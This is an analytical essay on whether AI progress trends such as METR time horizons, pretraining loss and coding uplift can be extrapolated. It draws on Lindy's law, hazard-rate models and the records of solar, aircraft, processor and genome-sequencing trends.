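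Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, so that effective compute grows 17.5-fold. If compute growth falls to 2.2-fold a year and efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, the slope on a logarithmic plot drops by about 29%. If efficiency growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the slope drops by about half. The disagreement over how much the line would flatten is therefore largely about whether efficiency gains depend on growing compute.

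Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains directly on small models. They combined public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together, these multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

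The low figure may partly reflect the small scale of the experiment. Patel and Han think new designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that cannot be measured in small runs. But better data may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han also note that pretraining progress could stall if developers run out of useful text and cannot make enough of their own, although Patel and Han have no particular evidence that this is happening.

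Some improvements work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If training runs stopped growing, developers would lose the part of efficiency growth that comes from reaching larger scales. Davidson expects this effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. Outsiders cannot check this without the companies' data.

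### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published data showing how its pretraining loss has changed, but not how much compute each model used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in predicting text is central to understanding advances in AI. This progress is measured by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

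OpenAI gave loss figures for 13 models it had trained, all scored on the same unseen text from its code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to these figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If compute had grown steadily and the scaling law had not changed, the yearly drop would have shrunk slightly.

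The factor of seven depends on an unusually slow first segment. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08, which would take 3.6 years at the fitted slope. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier. From GPT-4's release to November 2026, the loss fell to 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year, which is a quarter of the recent rate.

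The flat period would show diminishing returns only if compute had gone up while the loss stayed the same. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described the model that appeared around the break as two years of research bearing fruit at once. gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used compute that had become available in the meantime. If so, the steep segment is largely a delayed jump, and extending it would be a mistake.

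A rough calculation supports an explanation of this kind. With an α of 0.05, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.754 in a year takes about 43 times as much effective compute, well above the 17.5-fold growth in the earlier example. The exponent for OpenAI's code may be different, so the gap is only a rough estimate. Either OpenAI caught up on postponed scaling or its methods improved unusually fast, but a plot of loss against dates doesn't show which.

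The curve may also be less flat than it looks. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, the units a model predicts. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could have hidden some progress. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

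Capability kept rising while pretraining loss stalled. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own falling loss curve.

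*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much recent progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. Among openly available reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers uncertain, about half of their progress would continue with no improvement in pretraining loss. Poor returns to pretraining compute would then make the line less steep but not flat.

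### AI research labour as an input

AI systems that do research add labour without adding staff, so they could keep total inputs growing when growth in compute slows. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that this has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores on the company's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

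Whitfill and colleagues left research labour out of their model because they assumed compute was the real constraint. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the Anthropic result rules out the strongest version of that view, because progress roughly doubled when labour grew faster but compute did not. Shortages of compute for experiments could still constrain progress later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but that is little evidence about a one-month horizon in 2033.

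Diminishing returns can continue even while AI speeds up research. In the research equation, a large enough increase in effort raises the growth rate whatever the value of β, but effort has to keep growing faster too if that rate is to last. AI might provide that growth through a loop in which better models do more research and so produce better models. Davidson considers the loop stronger than before but is still unsure whether progress would keep accelerating with compute held fixed. If it does not, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

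The estimated speed-up of 1.9 times is a very uncertain guide to how much AI labour has contributed at Anthropic. Other reasonable analyses give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

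nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's single acceleration came in late 2025 and was of similar size. It could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, reached a year later. This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025, and it would make the faster slope a poor guide to how much further AI labour can raise it.

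Google DeepMind's experience up to October 2026 also gives reason for caution. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

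A steady index could reflect strongly diminishing returns offset by growing inputs, or AI labour that had not yet added much to total effort. Readers could tell these apart only if Google DeepMind published its compute and research labour alongside the index. Anthropic would have to do the same, because its faster slope could mean higher returns or more effort. Until then, a forecaster who extends either line is also assuming that its unpublished inputs will keep growing as they have.

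## Whether a trend needs a known cause to be trusted

Growing compute, better algorithms and AI's own help with research could all keep AI progress on a straight line, but nobody has established how much each contributes. Critics of extrapolation see this as a reason to distrust the line. Past values alone don't show when the cause of a trend will run out. For example, the training-compute trend looked steady in 2018, and only calculations of its cost showed that it could not last.

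Defenders answer that assuming a trend will continue is the best default when forecasters understand its causes poorly, because causal stories often do worse than the trend. Daniel Kokotajlo gave an example of a causal story in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025). Like the essay *METR Time Horizons*, he attributed the faster progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning and expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average once companies could no longer expand that training so quickly. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

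Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and METR's November estimate was even shorter. Because outsiders do not know how much room for expansion is left, the argument may yet prove right, but it was a poor guide to 2026.

### Lindy's law and the 22% estimate

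In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Scott Alexander proposes that forecasters should model a process if they understand its causes and otherwise rely on persistence. They can predict an epidemic's course, for example, from how fast the infection spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it. AI is a mixed case because forecasters know what data centres cost, but are unsure how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of data and do not know why scaling laws work.

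When no model is available, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Suppose someone walks past a geyser at a random moment and reads on a sign that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. They are very unlikely to have arrived in the last hour of such a long wait. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, the next one is probably close.

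The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. Let T be the trend's age and D its total lifetime, so that T/D is the fraction of its life already over. At a random moment, this fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if D is at least T + s, which means that the fraction is at most T/(T + s). Therefore

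P(lasting at least s more years) = T / (T + s)

The chance is one half when s equals T, so the median remaining life equals the present age. For the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 60/70, or 86%.

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, when most people say large-scale training began, which makes T seven years. The chance that the era lasts at least two more years is 7/9, and the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%. But Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary, and these probabilities depend heavily on it.

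| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of ending within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| 2019 (large-scale training) | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 (faster growth) | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

The right start date for the trend depends on the question. A date of 2019 or earlier is reasonable when asking whether AI will keep improving quickly. But extending METR's recent slope assumes that this particular slope will last, and it began in 2024. Alexander's wording supports the later date in this case, because he measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape.

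By November 2026 the faster trend was about 2.8 years old. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would take 9.5 months to grow from 27 hours to 167, and under the rule the trend has a 78% chance of lasting that long. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 1.9 years, and the trend's chance of lasting that long is about 60%. These are the chances that the slope stays the same, not that progress continues. The 2019 trend ended in 2024 because the slope got steeper, and the rule treats that the same way as a stall.

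The estimate also changes if a trend's present age is taken as its mean remaining life instead of its median. The formula above has an infinite mean, because it leaves a small chance of extremely long lifetimes. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long detectable signs of alien technology might last, derives the distribution when mean remaining life is proportional to age. If the two are equal, the chance of survival becomes the square of T/(T + s). A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years. Alexander describes the law in terms of both the average and the median, and says he does not know what his choice of distribution means for AI.

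He says that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level should either model the process, including obvious factors such as the growth of data centres, or explain why they reject the default. This is fair, but a forecaster who accepts the default must also accept a large chance that the trend changes before a distant target date.

### What the rule assumes about the observer

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III published the same formula in 1993 as a general way to predict how long things will last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that using the formula indiscriminately is unjustified, and that the random-moment argument alone cannot predict how much longer something of a known age will last.

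Before reading the sign, a random visitor is equally likely to arrive early or late in the geyser's cycle. After learning the age from the sign, the visitor can still treat early and late as equally likely only if they have no idea how long such cycles usually are. People do not give a 90-year-old an even chance of living to 180, because they know roughly how long humans live. Forecasters likewise know something about how long AI developers can keep raising budgets and buying chips, so they are not as ignorant as the rule requires.

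People also don't look at AI trends at random moments. METR's plot drew wide attention because horizons had already been growing for six years. If trends become famous only after a long run, people rarely see them early, and the rule will tend to overestimate how much longer they will last.

The rule can also seem more successful than it is. Gott gave 95% confidence that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would continue for between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. In an earlier critique, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Caves objected that anyone could have written down an interval that wide without any analysis. For a seven-year-old trend, the rule's 95% interval runs from about two months to 273 more years. A useful test would take many technology trends that had lasted seven years and count how many broke in the next two.

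### A constant chance of failure

Several researchers have tried to replace this ignorance with a mechanism. The best-known proposal for time horizons concerns how an AI fails during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance:

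S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is both the AI's half-life and its 50% time horizon.

The formula follows if a task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, however finely one divides the task into steps. For example, if an AI has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and Tuesday's work is just as hard, it has a 25% chance of completing both. This would explain why an AI that can do a day's work cannot complete a two-day task just by doing a day's work twice.

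The model also explains why horizons at different success levels grow at the same rate. Halving the failure rate doubles the length of task the AI can complete at any given success level. Kwa and colleagues measured nearly equal doubling times, 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon.

A constant failure rate explains the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons less well. It implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, which is about a third as long. METR's measured 80% horizons are only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord considered the fourfold gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough given the noise, but most other AI models also had larger gaps than a constant failure rate predicts.

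### Whether the failure rate is constant

A more flexible model lets the failure rate change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out. The failure rate is constant when k = 1, rises over the course of the task when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1, so in that last case an AI that gets through the start of a task becomes less likely to fail.

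A reanalysis of METR's data in January 2026 found k below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped the constant hazard rate. The estimates of k for AIs clustered around 0.6 and barely changed as models improved, whereas the estimate for people was 0.37. Values of k between about 0.63 and 0.82 would reproduce the four- to sixfold gap that METR measured.

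The table shows how much this matters for an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Chance of completing a 167-hour task | 1.4% | 13% |

In its March 2026 review, METR found that the Weibull and logistic curves predicted held-out results about equally well, so its data don't show which one to use. Yet by Ord's account, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic one. He concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

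A falling k may not describe what happens within a task. Suppose an AI has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success rate is 56% on two-hour tasks and 41% on four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict 31% on the four-hour tasks, since 0.56 squared is 0.31. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

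Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures them. Zhao looked instead at repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. The equivalent single task is longer than two hours if the rate falls during a task, and shorter if it rises.

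On METR's public data, Zhao found no significant evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models tested on TH1.0, the results suggested a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times. A rising rate would be consistent with early mistakes causing later ones. The results on TH1.1 were weaker. When Zhao included only tasks with real human timings, none of the ten strongest models showed a significant rise.

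These conclusions depend on assumptions that researchers cannot verify with METR's data. One is that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If they are harder, the same results could appear without any change in the failure rate during a task. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test AIs on the same task at several lengths.

Within 18 months, researchers had argued for a constant rate, a falling one and possibly a rising one. None of this changed the estimated doubling time of the 50% horizon, and defenders of persistence can fairly point out that a forecaster who ignored the debate would have predicted that horizon just as well. The debate matters much more for forecasts about 99% reliability.

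### Why the half-life keeps growing

Ord's model leaves open why h grows from year to year, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. An extension by Sourbut counts subtasks instead of minutes. Each task draws its subtasks from a large pool, and P is the share of that pool that the AI cannot do. A task with n subtasks succeeds with probability

S(n) = (1 − P)^n

so the half-life is about 0.69/P subtasks when P is small. An AI that fails 2% of subtasks has a half-life of 34 subtasks, and one that fails 1% has a half-life of 69. Exponential growth in the horizon therefore means that the share of subtasks out of reach is shrinking exponentially.

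Sourbut's best guess is that the reason is training data. The more often an AI has practised something similar, the less likely it is to fail at a subtask. If P falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, D, so that P = B·D^(−c) for constants B and c, then exponential growth in D produces exponential growth in the horizon, as exponential growth in compute does.

In this version, an AI that fails a task tends to fail it every time, because it lacks a skill the task requires. This fits METR's results better than independent random failures do, since all of an AI's attempts at a task usually end the same way. It could also explain Zhao's finding, because if two attempts succeed together almost as often as one succeeds alone, Zhao's test indicates a rising failure rate even when nothing changes during the task.

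Nobody has measured the relevant data or the exponent c, and the power law is itself an assumed regularity with no known cause. The extension also does not account for the gains AIs make by reasoning for longer, which require no new training data. It replaces a trend in hours with a trend in data and an unmeasured link between the two. This is still some progress, because a forecaster can look for early signs of a change in the horizon by watching the supply of data.

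### A forecast built from causes

The AI Futures Project has gone furthest in modelling the causes together. Its AI Futures Model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers. The original version first extends METR's line to the time horizon such an AI might need and estimates the effective compute required to reach it. It then projects the growth of compute and research staff, adds the speed-up from AI's contribution to research, and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Repeated simulations with different parameter values produce a range of dates.

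Many of the parameters are themselves trends or judgements, as the table shows.

| Parameter | Values the forecasters used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months, later 4 to 4.5 | METR's trend |
| Whether doublings get faster | Faster in the median case | Mostly theory |
| 80% horizon needed to automate coding | Three years, later one (Kokotajlo) | Judgement |
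| Growth of compute and staff | Slower than in the past | Projection, with expected limits |
| Improvement in AI's research judgement | Differs by forecaster | Past progress through the human range on other measures |
| Current growth of the ECI | 15 points a year | Recent trend |

The trend parameters have a large effect on the result. With Kokotajlo's other settings, replacing faster-than-exponential growth with an exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it forward to 2030. A commenter on a later version found that changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

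The causal parts of a model can introduce errors of their own. The earlier model behind *AI 2027* did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research. The forecast moved about two years later when the forecasters corrected this and other assumptions about how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Overall, the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, and the forecasters attributed more of the change in their views to better modelling than to new evidence. In early 2026, partly because of METR's faster trend, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

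METR published a simpler model with eight parameters, by Thomas Kwa, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

The forecasters have since reduced their reliance on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift corresponding to an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

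This is another straight line on a logarithmic plot, based on much less data than METR's. The doubling time comes from two surveys of Anthropic staff, seven months apart, with typical answers of 1.25 and 4. Taken at face value, those answers imply a doubling time of two months. The forecasters lengthened it to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. If the current uplift were only 1.04, his lower bound, an automated coder would be 44 months away instead of 21.

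A third version extends the leading company's revenue. The AI Futures Project found that all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated forecasts would be, because the methods share the model's projections of compute and staff and rely on growth over many of the same years. The forecasters also say they may have subconsciously chosen parameters to confirm their views.

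### Conditions under which the line should break

Under Lindy's law, the chance that a trend ends in the next two years depends only on its age and falls with every year the trend survives. The estimate would be the same even if developers were about to run out of chips. A forecaster who knows what drives the trend may conclude the opposite, that a break becomes more likely as a resource runs down, and also knows what to watch.

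If fast growth depends on reinforcement learning or rising compute, it should slow when developers can no longer scale up that input as quickly, unless something else makes up the difference. If it depends on practice data, it should slow first in fields where developers cannot generate tasks with checkable answers. If horizons kept growing just as fast in those fields without new data, that would be evidence against Sourbut's explanation.

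A mechanism can also imply that a trend will steepen. If AI's help with research drives progress, the horizon's doubling time should shorten as coding uplift rises, after allowing for changes in compute and staff. If uplift went from 2 to 10 and the doubling time stayed the same, the feedback would be weaker than the AI Futures Model assumes, or something else would be holding progress back.

Checking these predictions requires measurements that may not exist. Longer tasks cost METR more to build and to time, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might largely give up measuring horizons by 2027. He would rather extrapolate from high-quality uplift studies repeated every six months, but no such series existed.

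## How trend extrapolation has done in other technologies

A forecaster who does not know what drives a trend can still check how often similar trends have continued. Studies that tested the same forecasting rules on many technologies are better evidence of this than famous examples, because each side has its own. Defenders of extrapolation cite solar power, which official projections underestimated for years, while sceptics cite aircraft, whose speed record has stood since 1976.

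### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for how a technology's unit cost falls. They used yearly data on 62 products, from transistors to beer, in series 10 to 39 years long. The two most important formulas were

Moore's law: cost = B · e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B · x^(−w)

where t is time, x is the total number of units ever produced, and B, m and w are constants fitted for each technology. Moore's law, in this general form, is a straight line on a logarithmic plot against time. Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing by Theodore Wright, and implies that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Of the other formulas, one used yearly production, one used Wright's law with a year's delay, and two combined simpler formulas.

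In backtests from each past year, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. One of two formulas combining these laws fitted past data well but made such large and erratic forecasting errors that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. The other also did worse at long range, which they attributed to its extra parameter. This is good evidence for preferring a simple line to a more flexible curve when the series is short. Still, errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

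Moore's law and Wright's law performed almost equally well because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production x grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = w·g. Similarly, as long as compute grows exponentially, a plot of AI capability against time can't distinguish progress that depends on time from progress that depends on compute.

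Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, again found that the two laws performed similarly on 51 products, even though they gave Wright's law the true figures for future production. They also cite research in which costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. But Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of slowing production to test its effect, so their results provide little evidence about an AI trend whose inputs start growing more slowly.

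### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far off such forecasts usually are. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They replaced the fitted line with a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In the fitted-line model, a shock in one year has no lasting effect, because the next point should be back near the line. In a random walk, each year starts from the previous year's value, so shocks accumulate.

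Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes, takes their average as the slope, and extends the latest value τ years ahead. The expected squared error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope. With five yearly changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead, and the slope term is larger after that. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few points, which widens the interval further.

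The table applies the formula to a technology as noisy as solar modules, for which K is 0.15. Each entry is the factor by which the 95% interval extends above and below the forecast. The fitted-line column uses the typical scatter of six points from such a random walk around a line fitted to them.

| Years ahead | Fitted line, 6 yearly points | Random walk, 6 yearly points | Random walk, 34 yearly points |
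|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

The fitted line and the random walk nearly agree for next year. Ten years ahead, the margin of error is a factor of 2.6 for the fitted line and almost ten for the random walk. The fitted line looks so precise because it is fitted to the path the random walk happened to take, which leaves little scatter around it.

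Farmer and Lafond tested their method with 6,391 forecasts, each based on only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the predicted and actual errors matched. The random-walk intervals in the table are therefore somewhat too narrow. Chatfield (1998) describes this as a general problem in *Prediction Intervals*, where he notes that forecasts are often less accurate than a model's fit to past data would suggest.

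METR's original series was also short, covering 12 leading models over about six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to it with an R² of at least 0.96, which implies that models typically differed from the trend by a factor of at most 1.6. If all of that scatter came from a random walk, the typical yearly shock would be about a factor of two. The formula then gives an 80% interval for the date of a 167-hour horizon that runs from late 2027 to 2033. That is almost six years wide, compared with roughly two for METR's interval. This width is a rough upper estimate, because some of the scatter is measurement error, which does not accumulate.

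Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. Some trends in their data broke, but not often or sharply enough to make old data misleading on average. This favours using the longer window for METR's trend too, although most of the technologies they studied improved far more slowly than AI.

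### Bends that forecasters expected too early

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. If the price kept falling at its historical rate of about 10% a year, it would reach about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars, so the price fell slightly faster than the trend.

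Official projections of new solar capacity did much worse. Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace, reported that the International Energy Agency (IEA) outlooks from 2002 to 2010 put solar additions in 2015 at 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW). The world added 50 GW. In the main scenario of the 2018 outlook, yearly additions declined to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reported that, by the agency's first count, yearly additions had reached 605 GW in 2025.

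*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the errors recurred. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected roughly constant additions from there. It consistently underestimated solar, which was growing exponentially, but it was not bad at projections in general. A study of all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, covered by pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

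The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they show where current policies would lead and are not predictions. Its head, Fatih Birol, made the same distinction about the scenarios in a later report, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a single scenario as a forecast, since governments did introduce new support for solar. But the agency's five-year renewables forecast also proved too low. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* found that the agency's main estimate in 2022 was 76% higher than its estimate two years earlier for the same five years. New policies may explain some of that rise, but anyone who used the scenarios for planning would have expected far too little solar power.

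Extending solar power's growth in a straight line on a logarithmic plot would have overestimated it. Farmer and Lafond calculated that, if past growth of 42.5% a year continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which implies about 11% in 2025. Solar actually supplied a little over 8% of electricity in 2025, or roughly 3% of all energy by their conversion, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of more than three. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

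The research company BloombergNEF expects solar additions to fall in 2026, to 556 GW worldwide from 655 GW in 2025 by its own count, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). As late as August it had forecast 649 GW. China had replaced fixed payments for solar power with competitive auctions, and a glut of midday power had pushed prices down in several large markets. BloombergNEF noted that most analysts had underestimated solar for nearly two decades, but that in 2026 forecasts proved too optimistic. S&P Global's outlook for 2026, however, had predicted a decline, as Kumar reported in *Global Solar Additions Set for First Decline in 2026*.

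The IEA now expects 632 GW of solar capacity to be added in 2030, about the same as its revised figure for 2025 (Øvrebø 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). If annual additions do level off there, forecasters who in the 2000s expected a plateau will have been right that one was coming but will have underestimated its height by a factor of more than 100.

The United Nations made a similar mistake with birth rates. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander shows a birth rate falling steadily while successive UN projections each predicted that the decline would slow almost immediately. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, before rising slightly in 2024. Alexander notes that rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. Birth rates cannot fall forever, but that gave the UN no reason to expect each decline to slow just when it made its projection.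 But Alexander picked countries where the projections failed. Judging the UN's overall record would also require counting the countries where birth rates levelled off as projected.

### Lines that stopped

The official airspeed record rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to 3,332 km/h in 1965, doubling about every 12 years. At that rate it would now be over 100,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. Instead, the record has stood at 3,530 km/h since an American SR-71 set it in 1976.

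*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a smart engineer could have calculated the top speed of the last type of engine, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one. Alexander names nobody who did both. Engineers in the 1950s did understand one obstacle, which was that air heats an aircraft's skin more the faster it flies. Aluminium weakens too much at around twice the speed of sound, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium.

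But faster flight was possible despite the heat. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber in midair, flew at 7,274 km/h. It did not qualify for the official record because it did not take off by itself. The record stopped rising mainly because missiles and satellites had taken over much of the work that governments might have wanted faster jets to do. To foresee this, a forecaster would have had to predict demand as well as the limits of engines and materials.

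A processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it completes per second, doubled about every two years, from 25 megahertz in Intel's 486 in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in a Pentium 4 in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 gigahertz. Growth slowed because chips had reached a physical limit. Until the early 2000s, engineers had controlled the heat from each square millimetre by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. But transistors leaked too much current at lower voltages, so the voltage could not keep falling, and higher speeds would have overheated the chips.

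Some engineers predicted this. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that, on current trends, chips would within a few years produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. Yet the industry's roadmap from that year still projected that clock speeds would pass 11 gigahertz in 2010. Calculating the heat gave better warning than the roadmap, much as calculating costs did for OpenAI's training-compute line.

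Computing continued to improve after clock speeds stopped rising. Transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processor cores on each chip. Someone who measured computing power by clock speed would have reported a plateau that most users did not experience.

Forecasters can sometimes foresee a bend by splitting a trend into parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all. Even if turbines keep getting cheaper at the same rate, those other costs will make up a growing share of the total, which will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar, both kinds of cost have fallen by about 12% a year, so they expect the exponential decline to continue. Not enough time has passed to test either forecast.

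### DNA sequencing and a break downwards

A trend can also break by speeding up. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007, a drop of 35% a year. At that rate, it would have fallen to about $230,000 by October 2015. The actual cost that month was about $1,200, nearly 200 times lower.

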